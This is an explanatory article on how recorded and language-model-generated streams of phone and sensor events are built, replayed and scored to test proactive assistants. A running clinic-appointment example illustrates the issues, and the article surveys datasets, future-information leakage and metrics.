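# Recorded and Generated Device-Event Streams for Testing Context-Aware Assistants

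## What a device-event stream is and how it tests an assistant

A context-aware assistant is software that monitors what happens on a person's phone, and sometimes in the rooms around them, and decides when to step in without being asked. It might remind someone to buy milk as they walk past a shop, or offer to mute the phone when a meeting begins. Testing assistants on live phones is slow, and each version of the software encounters different events. Researchers therefore store a sequence of phone and sensor events, feed it to each assistant from the beginning, and record whether the assistant acts at each event.

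### A call from the clinic

Suppose a user has a medical appointment at 10:30. They want to work undisturbed first, so they turn on Do Not Disturb, the phone setting that silences calls and notifications, and then forget to turn it off. They reach the clinic early and sit in the ground-floor café. The front desk calls because the doctor has moved to another building.

| Time | Device event | What a good assistant might do |
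|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | The calendar shows a reminder: clinic, 10:30 | Stay silent. The calendar has done the job. |
| 09:05 | The user turns on Do Not Disturb | Stay silent. The user has just asked for quiet. |
| 09:06 | The user opens a word processor | Stay silent. |
| 09:40 | A friend's message about dinner arrives without a sound | Stay silent. Dinner can wait. |
| 10:02 | The phone's location moves away from home | Stay silent. The user has left in good time. |
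| 10:21 | The location changes to the clinic | Offer, once, to let the clinic's calls ring until the appointment ends. |
| 10:24 | A shopping app sends a discount without a sound | Stay silent. |
| 10:31 | The front desk calls and Do Not Disturb silences the call | Alert the user at once. |
| 10:32 | A voicemail from the clinic arrives | Stay silent if the user has seen the alert. |
| 11:15 | The location moves away from the clinic | Stay silent. Any exception for the clinic lapses. |

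The silenced call is realistic. The iOS 16 edition of Apple's *iPhone User Guide* lists the ways a call can get through Do Not Disturb: the user can allow particular people, allow repeated calls (two or more from the same person within three minutes) and exempt emergency contacts. A first call from a clinic that the user never added meets none of these conditions. According to the iOS 27 edition, the user can also have Apple's AI features let important notifications through, but anything the user has specifically allowed or silenced stays that way. So phones on sale already make a version of the 10:31 decision. The offer at 10:21 is more debatable because it interrupts someone about a call that may never come.

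### Events, state and interventions

A device event is one timestamped record of something a device observed or did, such as a notification, an app opening or a change of location. Android routinely logs such events. Android Developers' *Event*, the reference page for the system's usage log, defines an event as "a state change for a component" and gives it a type, the name of the app it came from and a time in milliseconds. The types include an app screen coming to the foreground, the display lighting up and the lock screen disappearing, but none of them records why the change happened.

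*Do Proactive Agents Really Need an LLM to Decide When to Wake* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that user activity is natively a stream of records, each with an actor, a verb, an object and a timestamp. The clinic's call would be (front desk, calls, user's phone, 10:31). Benchmarks usually turn such records into English sentences through a fixed template, and the assistant's language model then has to recover the structure from the prose. In the paper's approach, a small model instead reads the records directly as a graph, in which events that touch the same file, app or web address are linked. At each event, the small model decides whether to wake the language model.

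On a desktop benchmark, this raised F1, a score that rewards catching real needs and penalises false alarms, for all 14 language models tested, by 16.7 points on average. Much of the gain seems to come from pointing the language model at the right file or page. F1 dropped by 8.6 points on average when the researchers swapped in random files or pages, but by only 3.2 when they forced the assistant to speak at every event. The clinic case also shows a limit of the four-part record, which can only point to the text of what the front desk said in the voicemail.

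A single timestamp is enough for a call but not for a visit. *Know Your Streams* (2026), a formal treatment of event streams, notes that one timestamp per activity loses its duration, and represents each activity by a start event and an end event. The clinic visit starts at 10:21 and ends at 11:15. Do Not Disturb has a start at 09:05 and no end, so an assistant can infer that the setting is still on at 10:31, but only if the log is complete. *Activity Frames* (2026), which compiles recorded screen activity into structured documents, treats any period without capture as unknown, not inactive. If logging had stopped for half an hour after 09:40, the user might have switched the setting off during the gap.

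What the assistant is inferring there is a piece of the device state: everything true of the device at one moment, including its settings, open app, location, stored messages and calendar. Events change the state, and the state in turn settles what an event calls for. If the clinic rang a second time at 10:33, a phone with the repeated-calls option on would ring by itself and the assistant would have nothing to add. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agent*, write the assistant's decision as a function of both:

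P(t) = f(E(t), A(t), S(t))

Here E(t) stands for events in the environment, A(t) for the user's activities, S(t) for the state and P(t) for the task the assistant proposes at time t. P(t) may be empty.

An event stream is one user's device events, delivered to the assistant one at a time in the order they happened. An intervention is any unrequested act of the assistant, such as a suggestion, an alert or a changed setting. Interventions should be rare. In the clinic morning example, at most two in ten events call for one. In ProactiveStream, a benchmark from *Proactive Memory for Event-Driven LLM Agents* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026), human labellers marked 729 of 4,539 events, about one in six, as moments to intervene.

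### What a snapshot leaves out

A simpler test shows the assistant a single moment and records what it would do. ProactiveMobile, a benchmark described in *Perceive Before Reasoning* (2026), works roughly this way. The model receives a user profile, the device state, outside facts such as the weather, and recent behaviour, all in one context, and answers with a sequence of function calls. Several answers can count as right for the same context. In the clinic case, the snapshot would be taken at 10:31 and include the setting, the appointment, the location and the caller, and a capable model would presumably see how they relate. But the snapshot's author has already picked the moment and gathered the facts, which is a large part of the work on a real phone.

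*MemoProAgent* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an assistant's success depends on choosing when to speak and finding the relevant memory. It uses first-person video instead of phone events, but the problem is the same. The assistant watches a clip and has access to a written memory of the user's past year, which averages some 618,000 tokens (word fragments), about 0.19% of which are relevant to the reminder it should give. It must speak exactly once, inside a time window that people have verified, and a judge model (a language model used for scoring) checks what it said. GPT-5.3-Chat succeeded on 96.0% of clips when it was given the right memory inside the right window, so wording a sensible reminder was hardly the obstacle. It succeeded on 38.0% when it had to choose the moment itself, and on 15.3% when it had to retrieve the memory instead of receiving it.

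Zeng and colleagues count different kinds of timing error separately. In the clinic example, an assistant is early if it offers at 08:00 to let the front desk through, and late if it first mentions the call at 11:15. It interrupts unnecessarily if it repeats its alert at 10:32 to a user who has already seen it. A test that used only a snapshot of 10:31 would miss all three errors.

A test needs moments when the assistant should stay silent, because without them it cannot distinguish an assistant that always speaks from one that speaks only when it should. Zeng and colleagues therefore include 150 clips in which any remark is an error, because they removed from the memory the fact that would have justified a reminder. A phone stream contains many such moments. The dinner message and the discount arrive under the same silenced setting as the clinic's call, but the assistant should not alert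 the user to them.

With a stream, the assistant also has to remember earlier events itself. The call at 10:31 may include little more than a phone number. Its importance depends on a calendar reminder from two and a half hours earlier and a setting from 09:05, with other events in between. An assistant that kept only the last three events would have the arrival at the clinic but neither the reminder nor the setting.

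### Making a stream replayable

Replay means delivering a stored stream again with the same events, order and timing, so that different assistants face the same test. Two events, such as a call and an arrival, can carry the same timestamp, so Li and colleagues break ties by a fixed rule to give every assistant the events in the same order.

Each event also needs a known time at which it becomes visible to the assistant, which can differ from the time the event is about. *Time and Space* (2026), a proposal for how personal assistants should store their evidence, keeps the two times separate for every record. For example, if a ticket is bought on 26 January for travel on 28 January, the record is available two days before the trip. A photograph taken in 2023 and imported in 2024 becomes available only after the event. Li and colleagues do the same with home sensors. A summary of movement between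 00:00 and 00:50 reaches the assistant only at 00:50, because delivering it at midnight would reveal movement that hadn't happened yet. In the clinic case, a transcript of the voicemail must not be in the stream while the phone is still ringing.

The phone and the assistant's memory also have to start in the same state for every assistant tested. If one assistant begins the morning with the clinic's number in the user's contacts, the others should too. Li and colleagues start every stream with an empty memory, make the assistant commit to a decision before it stores the current event, and add the correct answers only after the run, for scoring. *ARE* (2025), a platform from Meta Superintelligence Labs for simulating phones and other environments, also uses a fixed random seed so that chance events in the simulation repeat.

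Test designers can choose whether the clock keeps running while the assistant thinks. A replay can wait for each decision before it delivers the next event, so slow and fast assistants get the same test. In *Gaia2* (2026), a set of smartphone tasks that runs on ARE, the clock keeps going, and if an assistant deliberates for a minute over the clinic's call, the caller may have hung up. This is more realistic, but it also makes the result depend on the speed of the hardware and the network, so repeat runs of one assistant may come out differently.

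If the user accepts the offer made at 10:21, the call at 10:31 should ring, but under strict replay the stored event still has Do Not Disturb silencing it. A test can either score each decision separately and ignore what it would have changed, or let the simulated phone respond. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment of the second kind, PARE, in which accepted proposals change the apps. Later events may then depend on what the assistant does, so two assistants with the same starting point can face different events.

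### Counting hits and false alarms

Scoring compares each decision with a reference label, the stored judgement of what the assistant should have done at that event. An intervention is a true positive (TP) if it matches the label and a false positive (FP) if it doesn't. Silence is a true negative (TN) if it matches the label and a false negative (FN) if it doesn't.

Li and colleagues give a full set of counts for their own assistant on 150 consecutive home-sensor events, where the only help on offer was a gentle check-in:

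| | Label: intervene | Label: stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant intervened | TP = 15 | FP = 24 |
| Assistant stayed silent | FN = 0 | TN = 111 |

Four measures follow from these counts.

- Precision, the share of interventions that were right: TP / (TP + FP) = 15 / 39 = 38.5%.
- Recall, the share of real opportunities that the assistant caught: TP / (TP + FN) = 15 / 15 = 100%.
- F1, which combines the two and stays low if either is low: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 30 / 54 = 55.6%.
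- False-positive rate, the share of silent moments that the assistant broke: FP / (FP + TN) = 24 / 135 = 17.8%.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, would be misleading here. This assistant scores 126 out of 150, or 84%. An assistant that never spoke would score 135 out of 150, or 90%, even though its recall and F1 would both be zero. An assistant that spoke at every event would have perfect recall with a precision of 10%.

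The false-positive rate can also make an assistant look better than it is. These streams hold 29 events a day, so 24 false alarms in 150 events mean four to five needless check-ins a day, which sounds worse than 17.8%. Adding a few hundred trivial events, such as the display lighting up, would lower the rate without reducing the number of interruptions. A late alert, however, can count as two errors. If the clinic alert is labeled for 10:31 and the assistant gives it at 10:32, event-by-event scoring records a false negative and then a false positive.

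Names for these measures vary between papers. Li and colleagues call the four measures relevance, coverage, effectiveness and intrusion. Lu and colleagues report a "False-Alarm" figure that is easy to mistake for the false-positive rate. It equals one minus precision, so it is the share of interventions that were wrong and does not depend on the number of silent moments. On the home-sensor counts, it would be 61.5%, while the false-positive rate for the same behaviour is 17.8%.

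### Two sources of events

A recorded stream comes from logs of real people's devices or sensors, which researchers later put into time order and give reference labels. Li and colleagues assembled ProactiveStream this way from activity trackers, home sensors and public code repositories, keeping in each event only the fields available at its timestamp. Researchers often measure such collections in user-days, each of which is one day of one person's data.

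In a generated stream, a language model simulating a user writes or chooses the events. It typically works from a persona, a written description of a fictional user, and sometimes from seed data, real records that it imitates or expands. Lu and colleagues used a model-driven simulator to produce the training events for their benchmark, ProactiveBench. In PARE, a model plays the user on a simulated phone and has to navigate it screen by screen. To send a message, for example, it must open the messaging app and find the conversation before writing. Each of PARE's 143 scenarios specifies what the apps contain at the start and schedules outside events such as an incoming email. For the clinic morning, the schedule would include the 10:31 call, and the model playing the user would decide whether to turn on Do Not Disturb at all.

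## Turning recorded phone and sensor activity into a stream

Researchers usually collect device logs to study exercise, mood or phone habits rather than to test assistants, and someone else later turns the files into event streams. ProactiveStream, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, draws on three such collections. HeartSteps was a trial of a phone app that encouraged people to walk. CASAS is a research project that puts motion and door sensors in homes. GH Archive stores the public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

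| Source | One stream covers | Streams | Events | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps | one participant | 9 | 1,456 | 367 participant-days |
| CASAS | one home | 4 | 1,624 | 14 days in a row per home |
| GH Archive | one code repository | 4 | 1,459 | long stretches of each repository's history |
| Total | | 17 | 4,539 | |

Each source sets its own pace. The homes produce 29 events a day because Li and colleagues cut the day into 29 pieces. HeartSteps produces about four, because the trial checked on people at fixed times, up to five a day over six weeks, according to *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019). An assistant replaying a HeartSteps stream therefore never has to react to a notification or an app opening. It gets a short description of the participant's situation every few hours. Here is one of these events, shortened:

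| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | 2015-07-22T21:31:48Z | Time of the event, in universal time |
| source_utc_offset_seconds | -14400 | Local time is four hours behind, so 17:31:48 |
| available | true | The participant could receive a suggestion |
| recognized_activity | STILL | The detected type of movement |
| google_fit_steps_pre30 | 0 | Steps in the last 30 minutes, from Google Fit |
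| jawbone_steps_pre30 | 261 | The same, from a Jawbone activity tracker |
| location_category | home | Type of place |
| weather_condition | Mostly Cloudy | Weather at the time |

The reference label, which Li and colleagues store in a separate file, is that the assistant should stay silent. The two step counts disagree, presumably because the phone lay on a table while the participant walked wearing the tracker. An assistant with only the phone's data would conclude that this person had sat still for half an hour.

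### Capture

Later steps cannot restore what the capture method missed. Academic studies most commonly use a research app that runs in the background on the participant's own phone. *EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) used such an app to collect data from Korean students. The app logged app openings, notifications, calls, location, and whether the ringer was on, silent or set to vibrate. For each notification, it recorded the app's name, a category such as email or message, and a visibility setting, but not the text. *AttenTrack* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also left out notification text. According to the paper, Android can report whether a user ignored, tapped or swiped away a notification, but the researchers asked participants instead.

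Research apps have trouble running reliably in the background. In the study behind *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025), Android's background alarms sometimes failed to fire, and some participants' study weeks ran longer than seven days. *Beyond Screen Time* (Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues, 2026) reviews an American study of 19 teenagers that used AWARE, an open-source research app. The study collected 74% of the expected data on average, but only 35% from the participant with the least complete data. Battery settings and parental-control software had interfered with data collection on some phones.

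On iPhones, Apple doesn't let outside apps log app use passively. Schmitt and colleagues worked with data from one sec, an app that makes people pause before they open something distracting. Users choose which apps it should cover and set up an automation for each, which runs when that app opens and, in some versions, when it closes. The data leave out the rest of the phone's activity. For a German group, one sec logged no closings, so the length of each visit is unknown. The app also changes the behavior it records. When it introduced a new pause screen for another group, weekly attempts to open the chosen apps fell by roughly 40% within two weeks, though some of that drop was probably due to novelty.

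Phone makers can log activity from inside the operating system. The data in *Act2Intention* (2026) came from a large manufacturer and covers 90 people from 1 March to 29 April 2024. Each entry records the time, the app in the foreground, what was on the screen, and the user's action, including the coordinates of a tap or the text typed. The listed fields don't include location or a separate record of notifications, so a notification that never appeared on the screen would not be recorded.

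An ordinary app can get similar detail through Android's accessibility services, which exist to support screen readers and other aids. They report taps, text changes and the labelled elements on the screen. An app that draws its own graphics without labels, as many games do, leaves almost no record in such a log.

Screenshots avoid this dependence on labels. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) took one every second on volunteers' computers and recorded the app name and window title with it. This method misses any action that starts and ends between two screenshots, and anything the computer never displays. On a phone, it would miss the clinic's silenced call unless a banner appeared.

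In *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue that screenshots of programmers' work lack the exact edits, cursor movements and terminal output. They therefore put a recorder inside the code editor and collected about 4.63 million operations from 1,246 developers in three days, or about 1,240 per person per day, compared with four for a HeartSteps participant. The recorder doesn't capture events outside the editor, such as a phone call from a colleague.

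All these methods also tend to record only one device. If the user listens to the clinic's voicemail on a laptop, the phone's log still shows an unheard message, so an assistant that doesn't mention it looks negligent.

### Cleaning and duplicates

Cleaning a recorded log can remove real behaviour along with faults. Tang and colleagues drop every event shorter than three seconds, review those longer than an hour, and delete any screenshot whose file is identical to an earlier one. The three-second rule makes sense for finding conversations with AI tools, which is their purpose, but on a phone it would risk removing real activity. *DAMMI* (2024), a dataset on daily activities, includes a log of 12,670 phone app uses from 2020, and two of the nine entries printed as a sample last one second. One is a glance at social media, and the other is a call entry that might be a logging fault or someone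 hanging up at once.

A messaging app may post its notification again each time a friend adds a line, so the builder of a stream has to either keep every copy or merge them. With every copy kept, the assistant has to make several decisions about one conversation, but after a merge it can't tell that the friend wrote four times in a minute, which might matter. *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models* (2022), a study of students in eight countries, avoids this choice by counting notifications both with and without duplicates.

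Filters on people can have a larger effect than filters on events. Schmitt and colleagues excluded 83 of 1,550 users of the one sec app because their recorded use was far above average. They were about 5% of users but accounted for 22% of the events. Zhang and colleagues dropped participants with poor data coverage or few survey answers, and they warn that this probably favours people with steadier habits.

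Missing values also need care. Zhang and colleagues fill in missing numbers with zero when preparing data for models that predict mood, which is workable for a model with thousands of inputs. But in an event stream, the assistant would take "0 steps" to mean that the user hadn't moved, when in fact the sensor was off.

### Cutting signals into events

Some logs are already divided into events. GitHub records each code upload, comment and review separately, and Li and colleagues keep those divisions, with one decision per event. A motion sensor, however, can fire dozens of times an hour, and few of those firings need a separate decision.

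For the CASAS homes, Li and colleagues join ten-minute blocks into 50-minute segments. Each day has 28 of these and a final 40-minute segment, which makes 29 events a day and 406 per home over 14 days. They fixed the rule before building any events, so they couldn't adjust the cuts to suit the labels.

One published segment runs from midnight to 00:50 on 21 July 2012. It condenses 84 raw sensor readings into a count for each room and a route: bedroom, living room, outside door, bedroom, bathroom, bedroom. The route lists these places in order but omits the times, so a reader can't tell whether the resident went to the outside door at 00:05 or 00:40, or how long they stood there.

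The assistant receives the segment only at 00:50, so an event at 00:05 reaches it 45 minutes late, and movements reach it about 25 minutes late on average. This delay may be tolerable for the gentle check-ins that ProactiveStream tests. Shorter segments would reduce it but require more decisions, most of them about segments in which nothing notable happened.

Tang and colleagues instead start a new event when the app or window changes. This follows the user's activity more closely than splitting at fixed times does, but an afternoon spent in one document can become a single long event, with the moment when the user had difficulty somewhere in the middle.

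### Putting events in order

Research apps usually keep each kind of data apart. *AWARE Narrator and the Utilization of Large Language Models* (2024) explains, for instance, that AWARE stores every sensor in its own database table. The builder has to make sure the clocks agree, then merge the tables by time. The HeartSteps event above has a universal time of 21:31 and a local time of 17:31, so a builder who confused the two would place a late-afternoon walk four hours too late. Universal time is useful for ordering events, and local time for judging whether it is a sensible hour to suggest a walk.

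Events can share a timestamp even when the clocks agree. The GitHub example in ProactiveStream gives the time in whole seconds, and a busy repository can easily log two actions in the same second. Li and colleagues always break such ties by sorting by event ID. If a comment and the closing of an issue share a timestamp, this rule can't establish which happened first. If the right decision depends on that order, the label for that moment is based on an order set by convention.

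Differences in sampling also make the order of different kinds of events uncertain, even when the records are sorted to the millisecond. In the eight-country collection, the app logged notifications as they changed but location only once a minute. A notification at 10:21:05 may therefore appear in the stream before the location record that places the user at the clinic, even though the user had already walked in.

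### Removing the future

A recorded log contains the whole day, so later information can slip into an earlier event. The commonest way is a summary stamped with its start time. DAMMI's log has an entry for social media that starts at 08:49:12, ends at 08:51:17 and lasts two minutes and five seconds. A builder could put it into a stream in two ways:

| Time | One event, stamped with its start | Two events |
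|---|---|---|
| 08:49:12 | Social media, open for 2 min 5 s | Social media opens |
| 08:51:17 | (nothing) | Social media closes after 2 min 5 s |

Suppose the assistant has a suggestion that can wait until the user stops using the app. With the first version, it knows at 08:49:12 that this will happen in 125 seconds, so it can time the suggestion perfectly. With the second, it has to wait or guess, as it would on a real phone. An assistant that learned to rely on the duration field would score well in the test but couldn't time suggestions this way after release.

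Other leaks are harder to spot. A call history labels a call as missed, but at the first ring nobody knows whether the user will answer. For the clinic's call at 10:31, the stream should first deliver an incoming call and only later report that the user missed it. In the computer logs of Tang and colleagues, each event has a start time, an end time and a written summary. The summary covers the whole event, so the stream should deliver it only when the event ends.

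Outcome columns are the most damaging columns to include in an event. In *data mimicHeartSteps*, an artificial dataset with the same layout as HeartSteps, each row contains the steps from the 30 minutes before a decision and the steps from the 30 minutes after it. Copying the full row into an event would reveal to the assistant whether the person was about to walk. Li and colleagues remove these later outcomes and the trial's random choice of whether to send a suggestion.

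Zhang and colleagues follow the general rule that a prediction at time t may use only records from t or earlier. For a prediction at 13:10, their summary of the period from 12:00 to 15:00 stops at 13:10. But their cleaning method could easily break this rule, because it fills gaps in numerical signals with a straight line between the readings on either side, and the second reading comes after the gap. Anyone who used this step to build a stream would have to cut the log at the decision time first, or else carry the last known value forward and mark it as old.

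### The order of steps in a replay

Once the events are in order and free of later information, replay can begin. In ProactiveStream, each event goes through the same sequence:

1. The assistant receives the event and looks up what it has stored from earlier ones.
2. Its language model proposes to intervene or to stay silent.
3. A filter compares the proposal with earlier interventions and turns a repeat into silence.
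4. The decision becomes final.
5. The assistant stores the event and the decision, and updates its memory.

The assistant can read the new event while it decides, but the event enters memory only afterward because the assistant could otherwise count it twice. Suppose an assistant treats a second call from the same number as a sign of urgency, and a clinic calls for the first time at 10:31. If that call were already in memory, a search for earlier calls would find it, and the assistant would mistake the first call for a repeat and raise the alarm. Storing events early would also make habits look better supported than they are. Li and colleagues' assistant accepts a habit only after at least three days support it, and today's walk shouldn't count toward the habit used to predict it.

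Events after which the assistant stays silent also go into memory, since an uneventful evening is evidence about a person's routine. The assistant summarises each day only after it ends. Each participant, home and repository has a separate memory, even when one programmer contributes to two of the repositories. The first events count towards the score like all others, so an assistant that relies on observed habits has to handle the first days without them.

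### Public phone logs

ProactiveStream has no stream of ordinary phone use, with notifications, apps and location together. Two research collections could supply one:

| | EmoPhone | DiversityOne |
|---|---|---|
| People | 282 students at one Korean university | 782 students in eight countries |
| Dates | one round a year, 2020 to 2022 | November 2020 in five countries, later in the rest |
| Length per person | 23 to 32 days on average | 28 days |
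| Notifications | app, category and visibility | posted and removed |
| Location | logged on change, with longitude shifted | once a minute |
| Access | public | on approved request |

EmoPhone is the easier starting point. It has 297 participant records spanning about 8,400 user-days, with 14 students taking part more than once. All participants used Android, and all three rounds took place in winter under pandemic conditions. The first round has occasional gaps of several hours because the app uploaded data irregularly, and in the second a fault spoiled the network traffic data. The dataset shifts longitudes in a way that leaves distances nearly intact, so someone building a stream can still identify a participant's home but can't look up whether another building is a clinic.

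Such a log would record the clinic morning's missed call, ringer setting and arrival at an unknown place. The calendar reminder would appear only as a notification without text, because EmoPhone has no calendar file. A person could hardly tell from these records whether the call at 10:31 mattered.

DiversityOne is larger and more varied, but has more gaps. Of the 782 students who signed in to the logging app, 666 supplied data. *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (2026) left out two of the eight countries because of missing or corrupted sensor data. By elimination, these are Italy and Mongolia, which had the most participants. *Complex Daily Activities, Country-Level Diversity, and Smartphone Sensing* (2023) used data from both, so the problem may be limited to certain sensors or copies of the dataset. Students could also switch off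 any sensor whenever they wanted, for example the GPS before a hospital visit, which leaves gaps on the days when a context-aware assistant would have the most to do. Access requires a research proposal, submitted through the project's data catalogue, DataScientia.

Newer collections record fewer kinds of phone data. *Act2Intention* has detailed actions from 2024 but no location, and FingerTip 20K has records of long-term Android use collected for task suggestions.

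### How logs age

The HeartSteps event above is from July 2015, the CASAS segment is from July 2012, and the published GitHub example is from June 2025. An assistant tested on ProactiveStream in late 2026 therefore works partly with data that is 11 to 14 years old.

Names are the first details in a recording to go out of date. Jawbone, whose tracker counted the 261 steps, closed in 2017. Apps also change names, as Twitter did when it became X in 2023. AWARE stores each app's internal Android name next to the visible one, which helps because X still uses Twitter's old internal name. A builder could use the internal names to update the visible ones, but would then have to decide whether people use the renamed app in the same way.

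Notification patterns are harder to correct. Since Android 13, released in 2022, newly installed apps have needed the user's permission to send notifications. The phones in EmoPhone ran Android 7 to 12, which let apps send them by default. A stream built from these phones probably has more unwanted notifications than one from current phones, and so more moments when the assistant should stay silent.

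EmoPhone also offers a rough measure of change over time, because the same university took part three years in a row. Zhang and colleagues calculated how far the distribution of each measurement had shifted, in standard deviations. For measures of phone use, the typical shift was 0.18 between 2020 and 2021 and 0.29 between 2020 and 2022. For social contact and connectivity, it was 0.20 and 0.43 over the same periods. These figures are consistent with logs drifting further as they age, but pandemic rules, participants and the logging app also changed, and Zhang and colleagues don't attribute the shift to time alone.

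The arrival of AI tools is probably the largest change. In the computer logs of Tang and colleagues, 7,222 of 28,528 events, or 25.3%, involved a chatbot or another AI tool. The participants were mostly students, so the share may be lower elsewhere, but in 2015 it would have been close to zero. Older logs have no moments when the user is already asking a chatbot for help, so researchers can't use them to test whether an assistant avoids interrupting at those moments. Now that AI agents can open apps for users, a log that stores only the app and the time also doesn't show whether the user or an agent opened it. Li, Jia and colleagues at least record requests to coding agents as a separate type of operation.

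Data on movement around a home should go out of date more slowly. People still get up at night to go to the bathroom, and a motion sensor from 2012 records this much as a new one would. The old CASAS data may be good enough for testing gentle check-ins based on such patterns, but it is a weaker basis for judging an assistant that mainly sorts notifications.

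## Generating a user's day with a language model

Ageing is less of a problem for generated streams than for recorded logs, because a researcher can give the simulated user the apps and habits of 2026, as far as the model knows them. Turning a short description of a person into hundreds of timestamped events that are consistent with one another is harder. Most generators do this in four stages. A language model writes a persona, then a plan for the period, then each day's activities, and finally the device events that those activities would produce on a phone.

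### From persona to phone log

The simplest recent example covers a single day, so the plan and the daily activities merge into one stage. Alajrami, Bohdal and colleagues (2026), in *LogToPersona*, give three prompts in turn to Gemma-4 31B, an open-weight model from Google:

1. The first prompt asks for a persona under eight headings, which cover such things as work, sleep, spending and the 15 apps the person uses most.
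2. The second asks for a timeline of 24 hourly blocks, from the moment the persona fell asleep the night before until they go to sleep again.
3. The third supplies the persona and the timeline and asks for the phone log. Each entry has an app or service, an action, a time and some context, such as the wording of a search.

The third prompt includes rules about phone use. For example, the screen must come on before anyone uses an app, and a sleeping persona can't do anything. The researchers regenerated samples with contradictions or implausible sequences. They ended up with 1,600 personas, each with a one-day log averaging about 29,700 tokens.

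For the clinic morning, the persona might include a bad knee, and the hourly timeline might place the trip and the wait in the café between ten and eleven. The timeline need not include the Do Not Disturb setting. If the model writes an event at 09:05 that turns the setting on, the call it writes at 10:31, perhaps two thousand tokens later, has to be consistent with that. A current model will usually get this right. But the log is only text, so if the model writes that the phone rings anyway, the error remains unless a later check catches it.

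Instructions meant to add variety also affect who the users are. The persona prompt tells the model to use unexpected combinations to avoid clichés, and suggests a South Korean marine biologist who manages a coastal project in Busan. Following this advice 1,600 times could easily produce a population with too few people in common jobs, such as cashiers and bus drivers.

In *PROEVENT*, Li, Pan and Wang (2026) decide the facts before the model writes any text. Their program starts with a planned event and changes its time, place or participants step by step, recording the true schedule after each change. A model then writes chat messages that match the schedule, and the researchers add noise such as off-topic messages and unrelated chats. If the clinic moves the doctor to another building, the new location is recorded before the model writes the voicemail, so anyone can check the voicemail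 against it.

A related method controls how much each record reveals. The pipeline in *P-ContextBench* (2026) spreads two or three related facts about a persona over four or five chat sessions and calendar entries, with at least two pieces of evidence for each fact. It also adds decoys about other people. In the clinic case, a decoy might be a message from a friend about their own appointment at a different clinic.

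### Breaking a year into parts shorter than a day

A single prompt can produce a day but hardly a year. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LifeBench*, generate a full year for each of ten users with the model DeepSeek-R1, and keep it coherent with a tree of events. Long-running events are near the top, and the model divides each one until every part lasts less than a day. The researchers call these parts atomic events. With the clinic appointment as an invented example, the levels might look like this:

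| Level | How LifeBench produces it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plot | The model picks up to ten storylines from about 50 candidates | A knee injury and the recovery from it |
| Thematic event | The model writes these month by month | Treatment, from March to May |
| Sub-event | The model splits the thematic event | Finding out what is wrong |
| Atomic event | The model keeps splitting until each part is shorter than a day | Clinic appointment, Tuesday at 10:30 |
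| Daily activity | Two agents negotiate the day's plan | Travelling there, sitting in the café |
| Phone data | The model writes records for some activities | Calendar reminder, missed call, voicemail |

Cheng and colleagues sample each persona's background, occupation and health from anonymised survey data. The model adds a fictional name, an address and 20 to 30 relatives, friends and colleagues. A mapping service supplies real places in the persona's city.

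If the events came only from the tree, they would all belong to a storyline. The model therefore revises the atomic events two weeks at a time, adding routines such as regular exercise and adjusting other events to the weather or the user's mood.

Two model-driven agents then plan each day. One plays the person and proposes a plan, using summaries of earlier months and detailed records of the last seven days. The other checks the plan for scheduling conflicts, unrealistic travel times and closed venues, and may add outside events. If the plan has the person leaving home at 10:15 for a 10:30 appointment 19 minutes away, the second agent should send it back for revision.

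Most phone logs miss much of what a person does, and LifeBench imitates this. For each day's activities, the model estimates how likely each kind of phone use is, and a random draw determines which records to create. The model also writes advertisements, random conversations and device notifications as background noise. Each user has 5,149 events, about 14 a day, and 8,046 phone and health records. An assistant under test would receive only the records.

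Generating one user's year in strict order took 58 hours. Cheng and colleagues cut this to under eight by generating many parts at once, on the assumption that days in different two-week periods depend on each other only through the atomic events. As a result, only events in the tree can have consequences months later. For example, if the model invents a quarrel with a neighbour in early March that isn't in the tree, the late March days can't mention it, because the model may be generating them at the same time.

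People who checked a month of data for each of five users judged at least 96% of the entries reasonable. Automatic checks were less favourable, scoring locations at 0.83 and trips at 0.75 out of 1, which is modest for a generator that uses a map while generating data. The researchers suspect that being unable to look up traffic conditions for the simulated dates lowered the trip score.

*Setoka* (Zeng, Chen et al., 2026) also uses a tree but starts from statistics. It samples five personality scores jointly, using correlations from earlier psychological studies, so a very outgoing user is less likely to be very anxious. The scores determine answers to a 60-item questionnaire, and the answers become habits, such as making small talk every other day. Different answers can add up to the same score, so two equally outgoing users can have different habits.

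In Setoka, each event is also the only source for all the records about it. A conversation with Alice on 20 April produces a call, a message and an app-use entry that share the same contact, time and place. A generator that wrote the call log and the messages separately could put the same call from the clinic at 10:31 in one and 10:41 in the other. Each of the ten users has about 1,600 records over two months, or roughly 6,000 tokens a day. That is about a fifth of the tokens in a LogToPersona day, though the formats differ.

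### Events as text in ProactiveBench

Later work on proactive assistants often compares itself with ProactiveBench, which Lu and colleagues published in 2024. Its generator works in six steps:

1. The researchers recorded real computer use with a monitor based on ActivityWatch, an open-source activity tracker. It captured keyboard and mouse input, web pages and programming tools. They merged the raw records into longer segments, and a language model rewrote these as plain sentences.
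2. Human annotators supplied a few jobs that a user might do, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote more of them in three areas: coding, writing and daily life.
3. For each job, the model wrote a scenario listing the programs and tools involved, their condition and the date. It also wrote example events, using the recorded ones as seed data.
4. GPT-4o, playing the user, described what the user does next.
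5. A component called the gym turned this description into detailed events, one at a time, with a random sample of the example events in its prompt.
6. After each event, GPT-4o wrote the new state of whatever had changed, and the simulated clock moved forward. Steps 5 and 6 then repeated until the description was used up.

The recordings influence the stream only indirectly, because the final events are modeled on example events, which are themselves modeled on the recordings. The recordings also come from computers, so when a daily-life scenario includes a smart light switch, GPT-4o probably had no recording of one to imitate.

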